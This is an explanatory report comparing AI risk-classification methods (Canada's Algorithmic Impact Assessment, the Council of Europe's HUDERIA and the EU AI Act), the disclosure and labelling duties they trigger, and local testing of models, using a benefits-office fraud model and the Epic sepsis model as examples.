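Canada has no general AI statute, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal institutions to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production, and to publish the result. Published descriptions of the assessment give different numbers of questions, probably because the government has changed the number. The figures below come from the May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

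| Group | What it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable groups, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it changes with use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of administrative decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
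| Data | Personal information, security, quality | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted and what it did with their concerns | 4 | 10 |
| Risk-reducing measures | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score, which it expresses as a percentage of 169. It then adds up its mitigation points. If these come to less than 80% of the maximum, the raw score stands. If they reach 80%, the department deducts 15% from the raw score:

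- mitigation below 80%: current score = raw score
- mitigation of 80% or more: current score = 0.85 × raw score

A current score of up to 25% means Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% means Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% means Level III (high), and 76% or more means Level IV (very high). The level determines many of the safeguards the directive requires.

Suppose the benefits office's fraud model has a raw score of 56%, which is Level III. With enough mitigation points, the score drops to 0.85 × 56 = 47.6%, which is Level II. The office needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points, since 61 is only 79.2%. A single point, perhaps for consulting one more group or documenting one more procedure, can therefore lower the level. The same reduction moves any raw score from 51% to 58% down to Level II.

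The deduction can reasonably be defended, because an office that offers a working appeal and tests its data creates less risk than one that does neither, and the reduction is too small to lower a project by more than one level. But the level is supposed to determine which safeguards a project needs. The deduction lets an office use the safeguards it has chosen to qualify for a lighter set of mandatory ones, even if its own are poorly suited to the main danger. With the fraud model, the main danger is that it will select some groups more often than others without good reason. The office could earn most of its mitigation points for privacy and record-keeping without addressing that danger.

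Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. The decision and impact groups together are worth 60 points, or 35.5% of the total, so a system with the maximum score in both and no points elsewhere would reach only Level II. A real system is unlikely to score like that, because one with grave effects usually handles sensitive data as well. But low scores on technical matters can still offset a high score on harm to people, and data counts for slightly more than impact.

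Another weakness is that the instructions require a department to choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an uncertain safeguard earns little or no credit. But for risk questions, it means that not knowing can lower the risk score. An office that never found out whether its supplier's model keeps learning during use could get a lower risk score than one that asked and found out that it does.

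Letter routing would probably be Level I, if the directive covers it at all. The assessment is for systems that make or support administrative decisions, and the office could argue that choosing a desk for a letter is not such a decision. As a rough comparison, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage the employment insurance workload show 30 raw points and Level I. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, but 30 points would be about 18% of today's maximum, which is also Level I.

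The scores for routing and flagging might be closer than one would expect. Both use the same model and much the same personal information, so many of the answers about the system, the algorithm and the data would not change. Most of the difference has to come from the questions about the project, the decision and its impact, which are worth 82 of the 169 points.

### HUDERIA's staged judgement

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, is optional guidance that states or companies can use in whole or in part. It has four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), consultation with the people concerned, a detailed risk and impact assessment, and a plan for reducing harm and providing remedies. It has no list of uses or fixed score.

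COBRA has four steps. A team with both technical and non-technical members first describes the system's purpose, its data, the role of humans and the people it may affect. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. These can arise from the application context, such as a history of discrimination in the sector; from the design, such as unrepresentative training data; or from the deployment, such as poor staff training or weak protection against unintended uses.

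In the third step, the team lists the possible harms and judges each one, for each affected group, on four variables:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm would be. A wrongful fraud investigation that holds up a payment is more serious for a family without savings.
- **Scope** is how many people the harm would affect and for how long. The team also looks at exposure, meaning the share of a group that the system affects. The Council of Europe gives the example of people on low incomes, who may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits.
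- **Reversibility** is how far someone can return the affected people to their earlier position, and with how much effort. An office can pay the money it owes, but this may not undo an eviction.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is.

The last step is triage. If the harms are insignificant or unlikely, the team can stop. If the system is incompatible with human rights, the organisation should not develop or use it. Serious harms may justify the remaining elements, starting with consultation. The team also considers whether AI suits the problem. The benefits office would have to consider whether it could find as much fraud by checking a random sample of claims, a method the Swedish agency used alongside its model.

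For letter routing, the team would probably find that many people face a small risk of delay that the office can easily correct, so the process could end at triage. But if the model tends to misroute handwritten letters and appeals have a strict deadline, some older claimants might lose the right to challenge a decision, which is serious and hard to reverse. The team would then have good reason to continue, even though the EU list puts routing outside the high-risk class and the Canadian score would probably be low.

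Fraud flagging calls for the full process because the harm is serious, falls on people with little money and can be hard to undo, and the Swedish results suggest that selection could be unequal. The team would then consult claimants. Under HUDERIA, team members should also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Office staff with regular salaries, for example, may not realise what a two-month delay means to a claimant.

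The method's weak point is the step from four judgements to one level. The Council of Europe suggests that users consider a rule for combining the variables, but leaves the choice of rule to them. Suppose that a team rates scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Routing causes slight harm to many people, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5. Flagging causes grave harm to few people, so it scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as routing. If the team instead sends every use with a scale of 5 to full assessment, only flagging qualifies. The team may choose either rule, although the guidance warns that a rule may need to take account of both grave harm to few people and slight harm to many.

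The Council of Europe planned to produce more detailed lists of risk factors in 2025, but the ministers' deputies did not take note of them until February 2026, according to its *HUDERIA Model* (2026). Longer lists make a team less likely to overlook a harm, but two teams can still give the same harm different weight.

### Why the three methods disagree

| | Letter routing | Fraud flagging | Do safeguards lower the level? |
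|---|---|---|---|
| EU list | Not high-risk | High-risk | No |
| Canadian score | Probably Level I, if covered | Level II or III, assuming a raw score of 56% | Yes, through the 15% deduction |
| HUDERIA | Probably ends at triage, unless errors cost people their rights | Full assessment, possibly a decision not to use it | They can, as part of the deployment context |

All three methods rate fraud flagging as riskier than routing, so the same model can move between levels when its use changes. They differ mainly in how they treat the office's procedural safeguards. In the EU, the fraud model stays high-risk however good these safeguards are, because the classification depends on the model's purpose. In Canada, good safeguards can lower the level. A HUDERIA team considers them when it judges how likely and how lasting the harm would be.

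The EU's approach is the safest of the three on this point. The office that wants to use the model also describes its safeguards, and has an interest in describing them favourably. If safeguards count only after classification, as duties to fulfil, a favourable description cannot reduce those duties.

The methods also treat unexpected harm differently. Only a HUDERIA team would be likely to see the lost appeals as a reason to raise the routing tool's risk level. Under the EU list, the lost appeals would not count, because routing is not a listed use. The Canadian questionnaire covers whether effects can be reversed, but a few extra points there would probably not move the tool out of Level I.

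### Self-classification, changing scores and changing uses

Each method relies on the organisation to classify its own system, at least at the start. The EU provider decides whether its product is exempt, the Canadian department answers its own questionnaire, and the HUDERIA team may work for the office that wants the model. They know the system better than an outsider would, which is a good reason to begin with them, but a higher risk level takes more of their time and money.

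The outside checks vary by framework. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the exemptions narrowly, and a national authority can reassess a system it thinks a provider has wrongly exempted. In Canada the assessment must be public, so a reporter or a claimants' group can challenge the answers. The HUDERIA guidance suggests publishing findings only where appropriate and gives no authority the power to correct them.

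A check works only if organisations submit material for it. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an article from the early days of the Canadian directive, cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. This is weak evidence about compliance today, but it shows that a duty to publish can have little effect at first, even when one government department imposes it on others.

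The same article reports two criticisms of the scoring, that a questionnaire may be a limited tool for evaluation and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation. Two careful officials could disagree about whether the effects of a fraud investigation are brief or lasting, and if the score is near a boundary, that disagreement could decide the risk level. Rounding can also affect the level, because one published range ends at 50% and the next starts at 51%. Scores of 85 and 86 points come to 50.3% and 50.9%, which fall between the two ranges.

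The scoring has also changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 now. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the team responsible calls the assessment a work in progress and has revised its criteria, requirements and scoring. A Level II from an old version may not be comparable with a Level II from the current one, so readers of the public register need to know which version a department used.

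These weaknesses could lead an organisation to place a system at too low a level. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to have independent assessors rate the same systems and compare the results with the organisations' own.

A change of use is harder to catch than a wrong answer, because the original classification may have been correct. The benefits office can turn its routing model into a fraud detector without buying anything or altering the model. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, and the office may have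 to prove the safety of a model that it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

In Canada, a department must review its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV. This makes sense for systems that are already risky, but the routing model started at Level I, where reviews are likely to be less frequent. HUDERIA also provides for repeated review, though a team that stopped at triage may not have planned any.

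All three depend on someone at the office recognising that the use is new. A manager who tries the model on a backlog of claims may think of it as the same tool with a different instruction. A technical trigger would be more reliable, such as a log that records which decisions use the model's output, or a permission the office must obtain before connecting the model to another database.

### Predictability and fit

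The strongest argument for a fixed list is that people can know in advance which systems count as high-risk. A company can check before it designs a product, and the answer is the same in every EU country. A claimant's lawyer can point to an entry in the list without first having to prove how serious the harm was. With a list, most systems also don't need an individual assessment.

In practice the EU list has been less predictable than this suggests. Companies have had it since 2024, but they still lack an authoritative account of where many of its boundaries lie. The Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III alone run to nearly 150 pages. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, and that the delay played a key role in speeding the postponement of the high-risk rules through the legislature.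 The Commission published the draft on 19 May. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting the draft and that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

A list also fits some cases badly. The Commission says that tax remission falls outside the entry on public benefits because it is not a benefit or service as such, even if it gives people financial support. A family can lose the same amount of money to a faulty model at the tax office as at the benefits office, but under that entry only the benefits model is high-risk. Case-by-case judgement handles this better, since a HUDERIA team would look at the loss rather than the legal name of the payment. But the family, the tax office and the supplier cannot be sure of the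 result until the team has finished, and another team might have decided differently.

One way to combine the two approaches is to treat the list as a minimum, so that an individual assessment could raise the level of an unlisted use but could not lower that of a listed one. The fraud model would then stay high-risk whatever the office thought of its own safeguards, and the routing model could become high-risk too if misrouted letters were depriving people of their appeals. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the individual judgement in Article 6(3) can only take a listed use out of the high-risk class. The EU has to change the list to bring in an unlisted use, such as the tax office's model.

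## How disclosure duties change with the risk and the reader

Once an organisation knows how a rule classifies its system, it can work out most of what it must disclose. The duties range from a one-line notice to a technical file that only authorities may read. Under the EU's AI Act, the lightest duties depend mainly on how people encounter a system, and the heavier ones on how much harm its use could do.

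| Form of disclosure | Who owes it under the AI Act | Reader | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Articles 50 and 26) | Provider of a chatbot or similar system; deployer of a high-risk system used in decisions about people | The person who talks to the system or whom the decision concerns | For a chatbot, by the first interaction |
| Label (Article 50) | Provider for hidden marks, deployer for visible labels | Anyone who meets the content | By the first exposure |
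| Instructions (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | With the system |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Affected person | On request, after a decision |
| Register entry (Article 49) | Provider, and any public body that deploys the system | Mostly the public | Before sale or use |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | Ready before sale, then kept up to date |

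### Notice that AI is in use

Article 50(1) covers systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), each new person must get this information by the first interaction, in a form that is hard to miss, so a sentence in the terms of use is not enough. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, so that a restaurant taking a booking from one can find out who the customer is.

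The provider can omit the notice that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Someone who gets the notice can treat the answers with more caution, but Article 50 gives no right to speak to a human instead.

Neither use of the benefits office's model falls under this duty. Claimants write letters and never interact with the model, and the Commission excludes decision-support systems that work in the background. Article 26(11) does cover fraud flagging, because it requires the deployer of a high-risk system to tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. But the EU postponed this and other high-risk duties to December 2027.

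The duty to notify people therefore applies first where less is at stake. Since August 2026, a parent who asks the office's chatbot about opening hours has had a right to know that it is a machine, but one flagged by the fraud model has no such right under the AI Act until December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection law does already require the office to explain in general terms how it uses personal data.

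Letter routing triggers neither notice, so a claimant who misses an appeal deadline because of a misrouted letter has no reason to suspect a machine's mistake.

### Labels on generated content

Article 50 requires two kinds of signal about synthetic content. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the images, video, audio and text their systems generate. Deployers must add visible labels to deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

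A deployer need not label AI-written text that it publishes if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to check the substance, not just the spelling, and the exception no longer applies if AI changes the substance after sign-off. If the benefits office published an AI-written page on new rules for parental allowance, the page would need a label unless an official had checked the content and the office took editorial responsibility for it. A letter to a single claimant is not a publication and needs no visible label, although the text might still carry a hidden mark.

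A private individual who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. The provider of the tool must still mark the deepfake, but Article 50 does not require a platform that only hosts it to preserve the mark, although the Commission encourages platforms to do so. An ordinary viewer may therefore see no sign that the deepfake is fake.

### Article 50 since August 2026

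Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, thirteen days after the Commission approved its guidelines. The amending regulation gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add hidden marks. Chatbot notices and visible labels had no grace period. Deepfakes made before August don't need a label, but a text written by AI in July and published in September does if it falls under the rule.

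In June, the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out ways to comply with the marking and labelling duties. Signing is voluntary. The Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, while other organisations have to justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information. This is a strong incentive to sign, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how well the marks work.

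Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes two kinds of mark. The company's models add a statistical pattern to their text, which readers cannot see but a detector can pick up. The company also attaches signed metadata to supported files, recording that its AI, Claude, processed them. It applies the marks worldwide and has extended them to older models, although on six of these the text mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words.

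A missing mark proves little, because the text may be too short, someone may have paraphrased it, or a screenshot may have stripped the file's metadata. A text can also carry a mark when Claude only translated or proofread what a person wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press officer who drafts a release and uses Claude to tidy it up, which leaves an AI signature in the document. The mark alone therefore cannot show who wrote something, and a school that punished a pupil based only on a mark would be misusing it.

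Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, adds that the rules have almost no practical effect on someone who runs a modified open model on private computers. This is a serious limit if the aim is to stop state-backed disinformation, since those who most want to deceive can choose tools that don't mark their output. It matters less for everyday commercial use, where most people rely on a few large providers. When Meta signed the code, it also warned that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land.

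An organisation that breaches Article 50 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. EU states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint one, but the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found in June 2026 that only 9 of the 27 had designated both of the authorities the Act requires. Another 12 had done so in part or had proposals pending, and 6 had appointed none.

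Denmark was among the nine, under a law in force since August 2025. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that in August the responsible ministry was still working on appointing supervisors, because a bill had lapsed when an election was called. The two accounts may be compatible if the earlier law covered only part of the regulation. Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

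Most of the evidence on Article 50 so far is about preparation. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the board of national representatives that coordinates the Act had enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on its agenda on 17 September. To judge whether the rules work, researchers would need to know what share of synthetic content still carries a readable mark when it reaches people, and whether people who see a label are less likely to be deceived.

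### Instructions for the deployer

An organisation that deploys a high-risk system needs more than a notice that the system exists, because it has to know when to distrust the output. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

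For a fraud model, the instructions might say that about one in five claims that scored 80 in testing turned out to be fraudulent, and that the model performs worse on handwritten forms. An investigator who knows this will start by assuming that a flagged claimant is probably innocent. Without this information, an investigator might read 80 as an 80% chance of guilt.

The benefits office became the provider when it gave its routing model this new purpose, so it must give the instructions to its investigators. The original supplier may have tested only how well the model sorts letters, and those results don't measure how well it detects fraud. The office would have to run new tests before it could write anything useful about accuracy.

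Article 13 does not apply to letter routing. The office could still ask for similar information in its purchase contract, and it would be sensible to find out how often the model misroutes appeals.

### An explanation for the affected person

For most high-risk systems in Annex III, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a human made the final decision based on the system's output.

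It is less clear when people can first use the right. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains most of the postponed duties, and the Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A claimant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face an argument about whether the right applied yet.

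Data protection law already provides a narrower right. Under the GDPR, people subject to certain solely automated decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must show how the procedure used the person's data, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. One way to meet this requirement is to say how much different data would have changed the result.

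That would help Alice, the rejected loan applicant, if her bank's system made the decision by itself. "With €200 less debt, you would have qualified" gives her something to correct or work towards.

The claimant flagged by the fraud model is in a weaker position. If the office refuses the benefit because of what the model found, Article 86 should apply. But if the investigator clears the claim after two months, the family has gone without the money for that time and may have no decision to ask about, unless opening the investigation counts as a decision with significant effects. A cautious office would explain the flag anyway, because a claimant who learns that the model used an outdated address can correct it.

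Canada's directive on automated decisions makes both notice and explanation depend on the impact level. The scale was simplest in the directive's original 2019 version:

| Level | Notice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | A general account of common results, for example on a page of frequently asked questions |
| II | Plain-language notice on the service's website | On request, after a refusal or other regulatory action |
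| III and IV | Published documentation on how the system works, its training data and the results of reviews | With every refusal or other regulatory action |

The government has since amended the directive, and according to Etemad, departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply with the latest amendments. The basic design still shows how a risk level affects a claimant. On the 2019 scale, a single mitigation point can move the benefits office's fraud model from Level III to Level II, and a refused claimant would then have to ask for an explanation instead of receiving one automatically. The people least likely to ask are often those who have the most trouble understanding official letters.

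### Public registers

A register entry is for people with no case of their own, such as reporters, researchers and claimants' groups. Under Article 49, providers must enter most high-risk Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. A public body must also register its own use of such a system, with a summary of its fundamental rights assessment. Private deployers have no such duty, so the database could list the credit-scoring product that Alice's bank bought without showing that the bank uses it.

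The fraud model needs two entries in the database because the office is both its provider and a public deployer. Letter routing doesn't need an entry. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the authorities can read.

Outsiders can learn from a register entry that a system exists instead of having to discover it themselves, and the reporters in Sweden could have used one to find out what data to ask for. But a register is useful only if organisations fill it in, and compliance was poor for two national registers.

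The British government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing public-sector algorithms, in 2021. In February 2024 it announced that departments would have to use the template. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 32 of the 87 public bodies that responded said they had already deployed AI. Yet in November 2024 the Guardian found only nine systems on the register, and no Whitehall department had added one since the announcement.

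By January 2025 the register had 33 entries, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The number had risen sharply in about two months, after nine months in which the new requirement produced almost nothing. Publicity may have prompted some of the increase, but departments may also have been preparing entries since February. The survey and the register aren't fully comparable, because the standard covers tools that influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly, including some that don't use AI. Even so, nine entries were far too few to give a fair picture.

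The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, but no law required public bodies to use it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and 70 of them reported 433 systems. Only about 5% of these, roughly 22, were in the register. Some of the others were experiments that might never affect anyone, so the share registered could have been higher among systems in regular use. But an outsider couldn't have used the register to find out which systems were in regular use.

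These figures suggest that an announcement does little unless bodies that ignore it face consequences. The AI Act includes one such consequence, which is that a public body may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database. This gives a benefits office a reason to check the database before it buys a system. However, the rule depends on the provider's classification, because a system that the provider wrongly treats as outside Annex III has no entry.

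### Technical documentation for an authority

The technical documentation for high-risk systems is the most detailed disclosure and has the fewest readers. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It covers the design, the training data, the tests and their results, risk management, and later changes. Small companies can use a simplified form. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an authority can still examine it if a harm is discovered late.

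According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can obtain documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. The Act allows access to source code only on a reasoned request and after other ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

An authority could compare the office's accuracy claims for the fraud model with the test results. Article 11 does not require a file for the letter-routing model, so if the office suspects that the model has been misrouting appeals, it will have to rely on whatever records it kept.

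### Limits on disclosure

Governments and companies usually give four reasons for withholding information: trade secrets, privacy, security, and the risk that people will game the system. Each applies to some information and some readers more than others.

Trade secrecy can justify keeping a supplier's code from its competitors, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to explain a decision. In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice held that a company that relies on trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the individual's.

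Privacy limits what a benefits office can publish about individual cases. Records of families with sick children can identify people even without names, especially in a small town. The office can publish totals for each group and let an inspectorate examine the individual records. Security can also justify withholding a detailed list of a model's weaknesses from the public, but the authority that must judge whether the provider fixed them needs to see it.

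The risk of gaming depends on which factors the model uses. Suppose the fraud model tends to flag claims submitted late on a Friday. A dishonest claimant who learns this can submit on a Tuesday, and the office loses a useful signal. But if the model flags claims without an employer's certificate, disclosure encourages honest claimants to attach one, which saves everybody time. An office that withholds all factors because of gaming should therefore be able to say which ones people could game.

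The usual answer to all four problems is to give fuller access to fewer people. For example, Anthropic lets anyone check a file for its signed metadata, but offers its detector for AI marks in text only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own output. A plausible reason is security, since someone with unlimited access to the detector could keep rewording a text until the mark disappeared. The drawback is that a pupil accused of using AI can't run the same check as the school.

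Restricted access also makes everyone else dependent on the few who have it. A technical file protects nobody if no authority reads it, and in June 2026 most EU states had yet to complete their supervisory arrangements. In Sweden, for example, a coordinating authority had been proposed but not yet appointed. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can partly fill the gap. According to the Future of Life Institute, all 27 states had named such bodies, which can request documentation on high-risk systems when they need it for their work. They could examine a fraud model's file even where the main supervisor is missing, but only once the provider has a duty to write that file.

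## How testing and human supervision are fitted to the place of use

The technical file for a high-risk system records how well the system performed in the provider's tests, on cases the provider chose, but a deployer needs to know how it will perform on the deployer's own cases. Suppose the benefits office had bought a ready-made fraud model, which the supplier had tested on another agency's claims, instead of adapting its own letter-routing model.

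The supplier's result might not hold at the office. If most claimants in the test had steady salaries, the model may wrongly flag seasonal workers because their income is irregular. The data may also differ, for example because the office scans handwritten forms while the other agency receives typed ones. Fraud may be rarer at the office, which makes each flag less reliable even if the model works as well as before. Workflow matters too, since a wrong flag does more harm at an office with a two-month backlog than at one where staff clear it the next morning.

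### The same model at two rates of fraud

Two numbers usually summarise a test of this kind. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and specificity is the share of honest claims that it does not flag. Suppose both are 90%, and the model checks 10,000 claims.

| | Half of claims fraudulent | 1% of claims fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 5,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
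| Honest claims flagged (10%) | 500 | 990 |
| All flags | 5,000 | 1,080 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9 in 10 | 1 in 12 |

The general formula is:

- share of correct flags = (sensitivity × fraud rate) ÷ (sensitivity × fraud rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate))

A supplier may have a good reason to test on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, since fraud is rare and an ordinary sample would contain too few fraudulent claims to measure sensitivity. But the "9 in 10" from such a test applies to the test set, not to the claims the office receives. For 9 in 10 flags to be correct when 1% of claims are fraudulent, the model would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 honest claims by mistake, instead of 1 in 10.

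Whether 1 in 12 is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. It may be fine if an investigator spends two minutes checking a document, but not if the office stops the payment first.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals have documented this problem better than benefits offices have. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of developing it. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

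Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on University of Michigan records of 38,455 hospital stays. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients, and Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level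 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

The gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came partly from how sepsis was defined, not only from a failure to transfer. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objected to its defining sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. The benefits office could have the same problem. A supplier that counts every repaid overpayment as fraud will report a different accuracy from one that counts only proven intent, so the office has to know what the supplier counted before it can compare results.

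In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

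| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was roughly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. But no single alert threshold would have suited all four sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flag there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

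Local routines affected the results too. The model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can get one. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. As a result, the figures leave out patients the hospitals would want to catch, about 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan.

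The study has two limits that also apply to monitoring elsewhere. First, the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. Second, the researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Their case for local testing is still strong, because the sites differed so much even after each had adjusted the model. Many hospitals have been slow to react to the earlier findings. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

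### Who tests what under the AI Act

A full testing cycle runs from the provider's first tests until the deployer stops using the system. The AI Act divides this cycle between the provider and the deployer.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What the Act requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Test before sale | Provider | Testing against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) |
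| Local test before launch | Deployer | Suitable input data, but no express duty to measure accuracy (Article 26) |
| Monitoring | Both | Deployer watches the system in use (Article 26); provider analyses its performance over its lifetime (Article 72) |
| Retest after a change | Mainly the provider | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) |
| Suspension | Deployer | Stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority if it may present a risk (Article 26) |

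Under Article 9, the provider must choose measures and thresholds that fit the system's intended purpose. It may also test the system in real-world conditions, and under the amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) it may do so with a future deployer. A provider could then try its fraud model on the office's own claims before the sale.

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for using relevant and representative input data, as far as it controls that data, but does not require it to check the system's accuracy on its own cases before launch. An office that bought a ready-made fraud model could therefore comply and still start with only the supplier's figure of 90%. The office that turned its own routing model into a fraud detector is a provider, so it has to test under Article 9. The lighter duty for buyers makes some sense because their supplier has already tested the product,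 but the sepsis results show how much that test can leave out.

A careful office would first run the model silently. The model would score incoming claims, nobody handling the claims would see the scores, and investigators would check a random sample. With a fraud rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 10 fraudulent ones. If the model flagged nine of these, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. But the 990 honest claims would give a fairly precise estimate of how often it flags honest people. The office would need much longer to learn how much fraud it would miss than how many families it would wrongly investigate.

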